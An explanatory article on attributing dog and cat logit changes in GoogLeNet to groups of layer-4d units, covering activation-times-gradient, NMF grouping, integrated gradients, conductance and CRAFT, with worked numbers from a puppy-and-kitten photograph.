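# How groups of neurons in image classifiers shift the logits for dog and cat classes

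## The classifier, its units and its dog and cat classes

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a photograph and gives a score to every class on a fixed list, such as beagle, lynx or teapot. The class with the highest score is its answer. The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute the scores through many steps of simple arithmetic, using constants learned from labelled photographs. No programmer writes down what a dog looks like, so finding out how a network separates dogs from cats requires examining the numbers it computes between the photograph and the scores.

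A photograph of both a dog and a cat is a good test case for finding which of a classifier's internal numbers raise the scores of dog classes and which raise the scores of cat classes. There are too many of these numbers to examine one at a time, so researchers group them and measure how much each group raises or lowers each score. Google's blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) gives the usual example of a part of a network that responds to a floppy ear, which raises the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". The research article behind the post, of the same title and year, contains the best-known analysis of a single dog-and-cat photograph.

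### From pixels to logits

The network in that analysis is GoogLeNet, introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014). An ensemble of seven versions of it won the 2014 ImageNet challenge, an annual image-recognition contest. Many papers call it InceptionV1, after the "Inception modules" that make up most of it. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or about 150,000 numbers in all.

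A convolutional layer turns one block of numbers into another. It contains a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, and it applies every filter at every position of the image. At each position the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. That last step has the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Written out, one output is

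$$a = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_i w_i a_i\Big)$$

where the $a_i$ are the numbers that the filter covers in the layer below, the $w_i$ are its weights and $b$ is the constant.

A unit, or neuron, is the part of the network that computes one such number, and its value on a particular image is its activation. A channel is a set of units that detect the same feature at different positions in the image. A layer's activations therefore form a three-dimensional block, with axes for horizontal position, vertical position and channel. The activations in one channel show where its feature occurs in the image, and the activations at one position show what the layer detects there. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses layer 4d to compare two possible classes for one image. The block for that layer has 14 × 14 positions and 528 channels, for a total of 103,488 units.

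Because of the ReLU, activations in these layers are never negative, so an active unit can lower a score only through negative weights later in the network.

GoogLeNet has 22 layers with weights. It begins with a few ordinary convolutions, followed by nine Inception modules labelled 3a to 5b. Each module runs filters of three sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) alongside a pooling branch and stacks the outputs along the channel axis. Module 4d, for instance, has 112 + 288 + 64 + 64 = 528 channels. Between some modules, a max-pooling step keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and halves the grid's width and height, so later modules have fewer, coarser positions.

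After the last module the network averages each of its 1,024 channels over the 7 × 7 positions that remain. The final layer then computes one score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of these averages:

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_{c=1}^{1024} w_{kc}\,\bar a_c$$

Here $\bar a_c$ is the average activation of channel $c$, and $w_{kc}$ is the weight connecting it to class $k$. At this last step, we can directly read how much each channel raises or lowers the beagle logit. In earlier layers, where units respond to ears and snouts, several ReLU and pooling steps separate a unit from the logit, so its effect is harder to determine.

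A function called softmax turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant $t$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Every term above and below the line gains the same factor $e^t$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+t}} = \frac{e^t e^{z_k}}{e^t \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

If there were only three classes, with logits of 10 for Labrador retriever, 8 for beagle and 7 for tiger cat, their probabilities would be 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Logits of 110, 108 and 107 would give the same probabilities.

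*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on what the parts of GoogLeNet respond to, describes logits as the evidence for each class and probabilities as the likelihood of each class given that evidence. This is a fair reading, although the evidence has no natural zero. A beagle logit of 8 means little unless it is compared with the other logits, and a group of units that raised all 1,000 logits equally would not change the probabilities.

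### From edges to snouts

According to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of the article, the earliest layers respond to edges, and later layers respond to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. To find out what a channel responds to, the article's method starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step until the channel responds strongly. Photographs from the dataset that activate the same channel then serve as a check.

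The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows the results for layers 3a to 5b. The table lists some of the appendix's examples alongside the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues report.

| Layer | Positions | Channels | Some of what the channels respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | simple textures |
| 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | more complex textures, still very local |
| 4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | dog eyes, birds, text |
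| 4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | trees, billiard balls |
| 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | dogs on leashes, wheels |
| 4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | dog snouts, snake heads |
| 4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | cat fur, turtle shells |
| 5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | balls, traffic lights |
| 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | mostly collages that are hard to interpret |

Researchers often study dog and cat classes in the middle layers of the network, partly because the units that detect the most recognisable animal parts are there. A unit's effect on the logits is easiest to calculate in the last layer.

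Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced the weights that connect such units and found dog-head units that take input from units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Over three layers, the network handles left-facing and right-facing heads separately, in two mirrored sets of units that suppress each other. Units that respond to a head facing either way appear only after those layers.

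A name like "dog snout" is a person's summary of some pictures, and it can be wrong. One channel in 4a at first seemed to detect the top of a dog's head, because the generated image showed eyes and downward curves. When *Feature Visualization* generated several different images for the same channel, some had no eyes, and fur texture was the better description. One of the photographs that activated the channel showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. No single name accurately describes a polysemantic unit, such as one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

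### The dog and cat classes

GoogLeNet's 1,000 classes come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that the contest used from 2012 to 2014. It has 1,281,167 training images, each with exactly one label, even if the picture also shows other things. The organisers chose the classes so that none contains another, so there is no single "dog" or "cat" class, and no logit for either. Anyone who reports that a group of units favours dogs therefore has to say which dog classes they measured.

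The numbered class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* makes it possible to count them.

| Kind of animal | Classes | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic dogs | 118 | numbers 151 (Chihuahua) to 268 (Mexican hairless), among them beagle and Labrador retriever |
| Wolves and other wild dogs | 7 | timber wolf, white wolf, red wolf, coyote, dingo, dhole, African hunting dog |
| Foxes | 4 | red fox, kit fox, Arctic fox, grey fox |
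| Domestic cats | 5 | tabby, tiger cat, Persian cat, Siamese cat, Egyptian cat |
| Wild cats | 8 | cougar, lynx, leopard, snow leopard, jaguar, lion, tiger, cheetah |

Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 dog breeds, but the list has only 118 dog classes. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues presented a separate collection, Stanford Dogs, in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*. It does have 120 classes, and a mix-up between the two may explain the figure. The list also has slightly fewer than 118 breeds, since toy, miniature and standard poodles each have their own class.

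The cat labels also need care. The lynx is a wild cat, so a high lynx score for a pet cat is an understandable mistake. "Tiger cat" is a loose name for a domestic cat with a striped coat, and "tabby" is a coat pattern; neither is a breed. The labels on the tiger cat images have faults. "Catamount" is listed as a synonym for both cougar and lynx, and the class "Madagascar cat", elsewhere in the list, is for ring-tailed lemurs.

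Dog classes outnumber cat classes this heavily because the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds in 2012 to test fine distinctions. Every class has between 732 and 1,300 training images, so the domestic dog classes have at least 86,000 in total and the domestic cat classes have at most 6,500.

Telling the breeds apart is hard. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), a report on one team's entry in the contest's dog-breed task, notes that two breeds can look nearly alike while dogs of a single breed vary a great deal. Szegedy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Siberian husky and an Eskimo dog, which are separate classes. People have trouble too. Russakovsky and colleagues gave trained annotators 13 sample pictures per class to consult while labeling 1,500 test images. If all the sample kelpies had black coats, an annotator might wrongly rule out a brown one.

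Having many similar dog classes makes it easier to study groups of units. Olah and colleagues observe that a network that has to distinguish more than a hundred kinds of dog develops many units for dog features. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, and according to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* they seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. A floppy-ear channel would probably favour Labrador retriever and beagle over Siberian husky, whose ears stand up, and perhaps do little to separate a Labrador from a beagle. Researchers can use the 118 dog logits to check whether a group raises the scores of dogs in general or only those of breeds with a particular trait.

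Cats are a useful contrast to dogs because the two are fairly similar. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared the activations just before the final layer of two other ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, using 100 images each of cats, dogs and cars. In both networks, the activations for cats and dogs were closer to each other than either were to those for cars. Some units therefore probably respond to both animals, and a group of these units could raise the dog and cat logits together.

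### An old network with well-documented units

GoogLeNet is an old model, and its accuracy is low by today's standards. A single copy, given one crop of each image, leaves the right class out of its top five guesses about 10% of the time. Researchers study it because its units are unusually well documented. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses it because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and says that the reason for this was still under investigation. Results from GoogLeNet may therefore look tidier than results from a randomly chosen network. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but they call this evidence anecdotal, and curves are much simpler features than ears and snouts.

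Two techniques measure how a group of units affects a logit. Attribution leaves the network intact and estimates each unit's contribution from its activation and the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit changes with that activation. Ablation replaces the group's activations with a neutral value, such as zero, and reruns the rest of the network to see how much the logit changes. That change is the group's measured effect.

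## The signed contribution of a group, worked on one dog-and-cat photograph

Suppose a unit in the middle of GoogLeNet has an activation of 2 on some photograph, and a tiny increase in that activation raises the beagle logit by half as much. If the same rate held down to zero, switching the unit off would lower the beagle logit by 2 × 0.5 = 1. The simplest form of attribution repeats this calculation for every unit in a layer. Its main weakness is that the rate may change as the activation falls to zero.

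### Activation times gradient

Let $a$ be the list of activations in one layer, and let $z_k(a)$ be the logit of class $k$ that the later layers compute from them. The gradient of the logit is a list of the same length, with one rate for each unit:

$$g_{k,i} = \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_i}$$

The first-order contribution of unit $i$ to logit $k$ is its activation times its gradient:

$$c_{k,i} = a_i\, g_{k,i}$$

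"First-order" means the formula uses only the slope at the current activations and does not account for how the slope changes away from them. Google's research article on the dog-and-cat photograph uses this linear approximation in all its diagrams.

A group also needs an activation pattern $v$, a list of how much of each unit's activation belongs to the group. For a plain set of units, $v_i$ equals $a_i$ inside the set and zero outside it. For a weighted group, $v_i$ can be any share of the activation. The group's contribution is the dot product of its pattern with the gradient:

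$$c_k(v) = \sum_i v_i\, g_{k,i} = v \cdot g_k$$

If three units have activations 2, 1 and 3 and beagle gradients 0.5, −1 and 0.2, their contributions are 1, −1 and 0.6, for a group total of 0.6. If the group includes only half of the second unit's activation, the total rises to 1.1.

A positive contribution means that the logit would fall if the activation dropped slightly, and a negative one means that the logit would rise. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the sign of a unit's contribution always comes from the gradient. A map of the most active units therefore cannot replace attribution. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) points out that such a map gives every active unit a positive value, whether the unit pushes the prediction up or down.

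The sign of a group's contribution needs more careful reading because it is the sign of a total across units. A group with a contribution near zero may contain units that hardly matter or strong units that cancel each other out.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested how much activation and gradient each matter in GoogLeNet. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters (channels, in the terms used here) that scored highest, switched them off one at a time, and recorded how far the logit of the top class fell. The correlation with that fall was 0.07 for activation alone, 0.49 for an average gradient alone, and 0.92 for activation times gradient. They consider the last figure flattering, since switching off one filter at a time is much like measuring a slope. The two lower figures still show that neither a strong activation nor a steep gradient is enough by itself.

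The method is useful in practice because it needs little computation. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient of a logit with respect to all 103,488 units of layer 4d. Removing units to measure their effects would take a separate run for each unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the same reason for using gradient-based scores in large-scale studies of language models.

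### Six groups from layer 4d

The photograph shows a puppy and a kitten. Google published the calculation as a notebook (a document combining code and its output) for Lucid, its library for visualising neural networks. The notebook runs the photograph through GoogLeNet and reads the activations of layer 4d ("mixed4d" in the code). This layer suits the purpose because it has channels for dog snouts. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also found that features from the layer's 5×5 filters seem specific to particular species.

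A second Lucid notebook shows the same photograph and layer unit by unit, with a generated picture for each of the strongest units at a position. Its notes suggest that groups may work better than single units for networks whose units each respond to several concepts.

To form groups, the code first flattens the layer's block of activations into a table $X$. Each of the 14 × 14 = 196 positions becomes a row, and each of the 528 channels becomes a column. It then applies non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the table by the product of two much smaller tables:

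$$X \approx S H$$

Here $S$ has 196 rows and 6 columns, and $H$ has 6 rows and 528 columns. Each column of $S$ maps where one group is active, and the matching row of $H$ gives that group's mixture of channels. Together they contain 4,344 numbers, about 1/24 as many as $X$.

A table with three positions and three channels shows the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\4&2&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

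The first two positions have the same mixture of channels, at single and double strength, so they form one group. The third position uses a different channel and forms another. In this example two groups reproduce the table exactly. Real activations are messier, so NMF looks for the non-negative $S$ and $H$ with the smallest total squared error:

$$\min_{S \ge 0,\; H \ge 0} \; \sum_{p,j} \big(X_{pj} - (SH)_{pj}\big)^2$$

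No formula gives the answer directly. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, start from a guess and alternate between two updates:

$$H_{rj} \leftarrow H_{rj}\,\frac{(S^\top X)_{rj}}{(S^\top S H)_{rj}}, \qquad S_{pr} \leftarrow S_{pr}\,\frac{(X H^\top)_{pr}}{(S H H^\top)_{pr}}$$

The top of each fraction uses the real table, and the bottom uses the current approximation. If the approximation is too weak, the fraction exceeds one and the entry grows; if it is too strong, the entry shrinks. The fractions are never negative, so multiplying by them keeps the entries non-negative. Lee and Seung prove that the error never increases from one update to the next, but they guarantee only a local optimum, so a different starting guess can lead to different groups.

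The notebook passes the table to scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library. According to its *NMF* documentation, the library minimises the same squared error and also alternates between the two tables, but by default it uses coordinate descent, which adjusts entries one at a time, instead of Lee and Seung's updates. The user chooses the number of groups. The notebook uses six for the dog and cat, and five for a photograph of flowers.

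The ban on negative numbers suits this layer, whose activations are never negative. It also means that NMF can only add patterns together, whereas principal component analysis, an older method that allows negative numbers, can describe an animal's head as one broad pattern minus another, even if neither pattern resembles anything in the picture. *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) presented NMF as a way to find the parts of a whole. The Google researchers accept that the constraint makes groups less efficient at reproducing the activations. They say that in their experience it also makes the groups more independent and meaningful, though they offer no measurement of this.

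The next step rebuilds each group's activation pattern at full size. The amount of activation that group $r$ has at position $p$ in channel $j$ is

$$(v_r)_{pj} = S_{pr}\, H_{rj}$$

Each group has one fixed mixture of channels, whose strength varies by position. A unit can belong to several groups, with part of its activation in each.

Finally, the code computes the gradient of a chosen logit at layer 4d, multiplies it by each group's pattern entry by entry, and adds up the products:

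$$c_k(v_r) = \sum_{p,j} S_{pr}\, H_{rj}\, (g_k)_{pj}$$

NMF uses only the activations, not the class names or the gradient, so the six groups are the same whichever logit the user asks about. This makes their contributions to two classes directly comparable. However, NMF can group units that raise the Labrador logit with units that lower it. Google's article mentions factorising the contributions instead, for users who care most about what caused the present output.

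The groups also apply only to this photograph, so another image needs a new factorisation. Some later methods produce groups that hold across many images.

### The contributions to Labrador retriever and tiger cat

The notebook prints six numbers for each of two classes, Labrador retriever and tiger cat. It sorts the groups from left to right by the image column where each is strongest. The differences in the last column of this table come from the unrounded values.

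| Group, left to right | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Labrador minus tiger cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 | −0.51 | +4.25 |
| 2 | +3.76 | −0.31 | +4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | +0.78 |
| 4 | +0.71 | +0.68 | +0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | +1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | +0.77 | −2.89 |
| Sum | +4.37 | −0.17 | +4.54 |

The differences fall steadily from left to right. The two leftmost groups favour Labrador retriever by about four points each, and the two rightmost favour tiger cat. This pattern makes sense for a picture with two animals in it, but the groups are ordered only by the column where each one peaks, and neither that position nor the sign of the difference shows what a group responds to. The notebook also uses the technique from *Feature Visualization* to generate a picture for each group. A viewer may want to name the group after its picture, but the contributions do not depend on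 the name.

A group can favour a class by raising that class's logit, lowering the other's, or both. Groups 1 and 2 favour Labrador almost entirely by raising its logit. Group 6 favours tiger cat mostly by lowering the Labrador logit, which accounts for nearly three quarters of its 2.89 points. Group 5 also favours tiger cat, but more than two thirds of its effect comes from raising the tiger cat logit. Ranking the groups by the tiger cat column alone would put group 5 well above group 6, although group 6 does more to separate the two classes.

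Group 3 lowers both logits, but it lowers the tiger cat logit by 0.78 more than the Labrador retriever logit, so its net effect favours Labrador retriever. Calling it evidence for a Labrador would be misleading, since the estimated Labrador logit would be higher without it.

Group 4 raises both logits by almost the same amount, so it does very little to separate the two classes. It might raise both relative to the other 998, or it might raise all 1,000 logits equally, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. The contributions to two logits aren't enough to tell which. A contribution to one logit therefore has to be compared with contributions to others, and later work often measures contributions to the difference between two logits.

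### Why the six numbers do not add up to the logit

The bottom row of the table leaves out two things, so its values, 4.37 for Labrador retriever and −0.17 for tiger cat, are not the network's scores for the two classes.

One is the part of the activations that NMF fails to reproduce. Six groups cannot describe 103,488 activations exactly, so there is a remainder $R = X - SH$, which has its own dot product with the gradient. Scikit-learn records the overall size of this remainder, but the notebook does not print it. The size alone would not show how much the remainder affects the logit, because NMF weights errors equally across units, while an error changes the logit more where the gradient is steep.

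The other omission comes from the later layers. Modules 4e, 5a and 5b follow 4d, and each of them contains ReLUs. There is also a max-pooling step on the way. As long as no ReLU switches on or off and no max-pooling step picks a different winner, the logit is a straight-line function of the activations in 4d. It has a slope, the gradient, and it has an intercept $\beta_k$, which collects the constants that the later filters add. For this photograph the full account is

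$$z_k = \sum_{r=1}^{6} c_k(v_r) \;+\; R \cdot g_k \;+\; \beta_k$$

The notebook prints only the terms of the sum, so the tiger cat logit could be high even though the total for tiger cat is −0.17.

The equation is exact for the photograph with every group in place, but it does not predict the effect of removing a group. Removing a large group can switch many later ReLUs on or off, which moves the network to a different linear piece with a different slope and intercept.

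Max pooling also adds some noise, because the largest unit in each neighbourhood gets all of the gradient that passes back through the pooling, and a unit that is only slightly smaller gets none. Google's heatmaps of image positions smooth this out, but the notebook's code for groups uses the plain gradient. Adding up many positions probably averages out some of the noise.

### When the slope at one point misleads

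In the simplest case, the logit depends on the activation $a$ of a single unit through $z = \min(1, a)$. The logit rises with the activation until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays flat, which is known as saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, write the same function as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$. A ReLU network can therefore produce it with a later unit that lowers the logit until $a$ reaches 1 and outputs zero after that.

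At $a = 2$ the slope is zero, so activation times gradient gives a contribution of 2 × 0 = 0. But setting the unit to zero lowers the logit from 1 to 0, so the effect of removing it is 1. In the equation above, the intercept accounts for the whole logit.

The estimate can also be too large. For example, if $z = \max(0, a - 1)$, the unit has no effect until its activation passes 1. At $a = 1.1$ the slope is 1 and the estimated contribution is 1.1, but removing the unit lowers the logit by only 0.1. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this function as a warning. The estimate becomes too large just above 1, but their printed input is just below 1, where the slope is zero and the estimate is correct.

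The estimated contribution can also have the wrong sign, for example when the logit rises with a unit's activation and then declines gently. With $z = \min(a,\; 2 - a/2)$, the slope at $a = 2$ is −0.5, so the estimated contribution is 2 × (−0.5) = −1. But removing the unit lowers the logit from 1 to 0, so the unit's real effect is +1.

| Logit as a function of one unit | Activation | Activation × gradient | Integrated gradients | Removal to zero |
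|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a)$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\max(0, a-1)$ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $\min(a,\; 2-a/2)$ | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients is the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to deal with saturation. In place of the slope at one point, it uses the average slope along a straight path from a baseline $a'$ to the actual activations $a$:

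$$\mathrm{IG}_{k,i} = (a_i - a'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_i}\big(a' + \alpha\,(a - a')\big)\, d\alpha$$

For $\min(1, a)$, the path runs from the baseline of 0 to the activation of 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5, and the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. A computer approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at points along the path. Four evenly spaced points, at activations of 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, have slopes of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which give the same contribution. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues mention between 20 and 300 evaluations.

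The method has a property called completeness. The contributions of all the units add up to the full difference between the logit and its value at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_{k,i} = z_k(a) - z_k(a')$$

Under integrated gradients, the units' contributions add up to the total change in the logit, a property called completeness. This holds because each small step along the path changes the logit by the sum, over all units, of the unit's step times its gradient. Adding up all the steps gives the total change, and integrated gradients divides that total among the units. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives a contribution's size and sign their meaning. Activation times gradient does not guarantee completeness, so a contribution of +3.75 in the notebook's output is not a share of any known total.

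The method would be simple to apply to the six groups. With a zero baseline, each group's pattern is multiplied by the average gradient along the path instead of the gradient at its end. The six contributions and the remainder's contribution would then add up exactly to the photograph's logit minus the logit that the later layers produce when all activations in 4d are zero. The six contributions alone would still leave out the remainder, because it comes from NMF and not from the gradient.

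Other paths from the baseline to the activations also satisfy completeness, but they can divide the total differently. Suppose $z = \min(a_1, a_2)$, with $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Along the straight path, $a_1$ is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. A path that raises $a_1$ first and then $a_2$ gives all the credit to $a_2$. Averaging over both orders gives each activation half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

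They argue that the straight path is the only single path that always treats two interchangeable units alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics, notes that several sets of axioms now lead to the straight path, but that each proof restricts in advance which methods and paths are allowed.

Neuron conductance, the measure that Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, puts the baseline in the pixels. The photograph fades in from black, and the method follows each hidden unit along the way. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the formula reduces to

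$$\mathrm{Cond}_{k,i} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_i}\, \frac{d a_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Conductance is a path integral within the hidden layer, along the curve the activations trace as the image brightens. For any one layer, the conductances add up to the logit for the photograph minus the logit for a black image. Dhamdhere and colleagues compute the conductance of a set of units, such as all the units of a channel, by adding up the conductances of its members.

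The evidence that averaging the gradient helps in practice is mixed. In the GoogLeNet test that switched off single filters, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the measured effect, compared with 0.92 for activation times gradient, though the test's design favours the latter. Conductance did better at picking out the filters that matter for a class. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five classes, one of them all dogs, selected filters by each score, and trained a simple classifier on the selected filters. With five filters, the classifier's accuracy over the four sets was 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient. With twenty filters, the accuracies were closer, at 88% and 84%.

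Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of units in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They reset the tenth of a layer's units that differed most from their baseline values, then compared the change in output with the sum of those units' contributions. Averaging the gradient barely changed the mean error, which was 457.9 with averaging and 457.3 without it in one layer, and 255.5 and 255.3 in the next. Completeness did not help, because it fixes the total contribution of all the units in a layer but not the effect of resetting a tenth of them. Shrikumar and colleagues still advise against using the single gradient in most cases because of saturation, and warn readers not to generalise from the similar errors in this test.

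### Where the methods agree exactly

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that all of these methods give the same answer when everything between the layer and the logit is linear and the baseline is zero. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so averaging it changes nothing, and removing an input subtracts its weight times its value from the logit.

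GoogLeNet meets this condition after its last module, 5b, because the average over 49 positions and the final weighted sum are both linear. A unit in channel $c$ with activation $a$ therefore contributes exactly $w_{kc}\,a/49$ to logit $k$, whether a researcher uses the gradient, integrated gradients or removal. The three methods also agree for any group of units in 5b, and the contributions of separate groups add exactly. However, researchers who want groups that correspond to parts of animals have to use earlier layers such as 4d, where the methods agree only approximately.

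Integrated gradients can also match removal exactly in a nonlinear network, if the path changes one group and leaves everything else alone. Let the pattern $v$ fade out while the other activations keep their values. By completeness, the integral equals the change in the logit from removing $v$:

$$\int_0^1 v \cdot g_k\big(a - (1-\alpha)\,v\big)\, d\alpha = z_k(a) - z_k(a - v)$$

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses this fact in small language models, fading one component at a time between its average and its actual activation. The match is exact except for the error from approximating the integral with a finite number of points. A single rerun without the group is a simpler way to get the group's total effect, but the integral also breaks that effect down by unit.

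### Doubts about the method

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" said that there did not yet seem to be a clear right answer among the available attribution methods, and that recent work had found many of them unreliable. It also raised the possibility that attribution is fundamentally flawed, because an output can depend on combinations of inputs that no division of credit captures. For example, how the credit for $\min(a_1, a_2)$ is split between $a_1$ and $a_2$ depends on the path used to compute it.

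They reply that path-dependence is less of a problem closer to the output. The relationship between adjacent layers is essentially linear, and they consider attribution there reliable. Over longer distances, they had found attribution from high-level features to the output much more consistent than attribution from the pixels. They concluded that path-dependence was not a dominating concern.

The first half of the reply is sound, but it doesn't apply to the dog-and-cat numbers, because 4d is three modules away from the final layer. The second half is plausible, and the 0.92 correlation for single filters in GoogLeNet gives it some support. Removing a large group is a harder test because it moves the network much further from the point where the gradient was measured.

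Later studies of other networks give reasons for caution. They use attribution patching, a method closely related to activation times gradient. It takes the activation on a different input as the baseline and multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compared this method with actually replacing the activations in the language models GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Most of the error came from the curvature of the output, and one additional calculation with second derivatives can correct for it. That correction would not help at layer 4d of GoogLeNet, because the logits are a piecewise linear function of that layer's activations and the second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere. Averaging the gradient along a path does account for the kinks where the linear pieces meet.

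*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, the gradient estimates had no significant correlation with the measured effects of replacement (r = 0.09). For most changes to the instructions, the estimates were reasonably close in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. This is the opposite of what Google's paper would suggest. For changes to directions, the estimated effect was the largest positive one, but the measured effect was negative.

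π0.5 shows that a wrong sign can occur outside toy functions, but it is a robot controller, a very different network from GoogLeNet, and it does not show that the signs in the Labrador and tiger cat table are wrong. The signs of groups 1 and 2 for Labrador retriever are probably correct because those contributions are large. Smaller entries, such as group 2's −0.31 for tiger cat, are more doubtful. Rerunning the later layers six times, with a different group removed each time, would check all twelve numbers.

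## Ways to form groups of units

Google's notebook formed the six groups in the dog-and-cat photograph from channels that are active together, using only that image. A different rule would give different groups in the same layer, with different contributions to the Labrador retriever and tiger cat logits.

In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on vision models, Fel (2024) separates extracting groups from estimating their importance. Fel treats extraction as dictionary learning, which represents each list of numbers as a mixture of patterns from a shared collection, and shows that the importance estimates implicitly use attribution. A researcher can therefore form groups by one rule and measure their effect on a logit by another.

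### What the members of a group share

The simplest group is a channel, which many papers call a neuron. This grouping needs no fitting, but polysemantic channels are hard to interpret.

NMF and similar methods group channels by their activations. Suppose channels A and B both have an activation of 4 on every dog photograph and 0 on every cat photograph. A raises the beagle logit by 0.5 for each unit of activation, and B lowers it by 0.5. NMF would put them in one group, and on dog photographs that group would contribute 2 − 2 = 0 to the beagle logit. Grouping by contribution would separate them, since A contributes +2 and B contributes −2.

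Another way to group units is by the connections between layers. A channel that detects dog heads can be grouped with the eye, snout and fur channels that feed into it, even though those channels respond to different things.

### One image, one class or a whole dataset

Groups fitted to one photograph can support a claim about that photograph, such as that a mixture of channels raised its Labrador logit, but they do not show that the network uses the same mixture for other photographs of Labradors.

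To support a claim about how the network recognises Labradors in general, a researcher has to fit groups to many Labrador images. But a group fitted this way might be equally active on beagles, or on the sofas that both breeds lie on, so showing that it is specific to Labradors also requires measuring its activity on images of other classes. Groups fitted to a whole dataset make this comparison easy, but they may miss patterns that matter in only a few unusual photographs.

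### CRAFT: factorising crops from one class

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) extended NMF from a single photograph to a class. To study beagles, for example, the method collects the images the network labels as beagles, including those it labels wrongly. Leaving out the mistakes could hide biases in the network.

CRAFT cuts images into crops, enlarges each crop to the network's input size and records the activations of one layer. In a convolutional network, it averages each channel over all positions, so each crop becomes one row of a table. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) then finds a few mixtures of channels and the amount of each mixture in every crop. People can look at the crops with the most of a mixture to help judge what it responds to. For the class "chain saw" in ResNet50V2, two of the six mixtures seemed to respond to parts of the saw, the engine and the blade,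 and the other four to human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

The mixtures stay fixed after this step. For a new photograph, CRAFT finds the non-negative amounts of these mixtures that best reproduce the photograph's activations, so photographs can be compared group by group. Fel and colleagues applied this to a picture of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet-50 had labelled "shovel". The two most influential groups responded to dirt and to ski pants, which people often wear while shovelling snow.

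To rank the groups, CRAFT uses total Sobol indices, a measure from the field of sensitivity analysis. It multiplies the amount of each group by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the later layers to get an output $Y$. After many repetitions, the index of group $i$ is

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the multipliers of all the other groups. The top of the fraction is the variance that remains, on average, when only group $i$'s multiplier is free to change.

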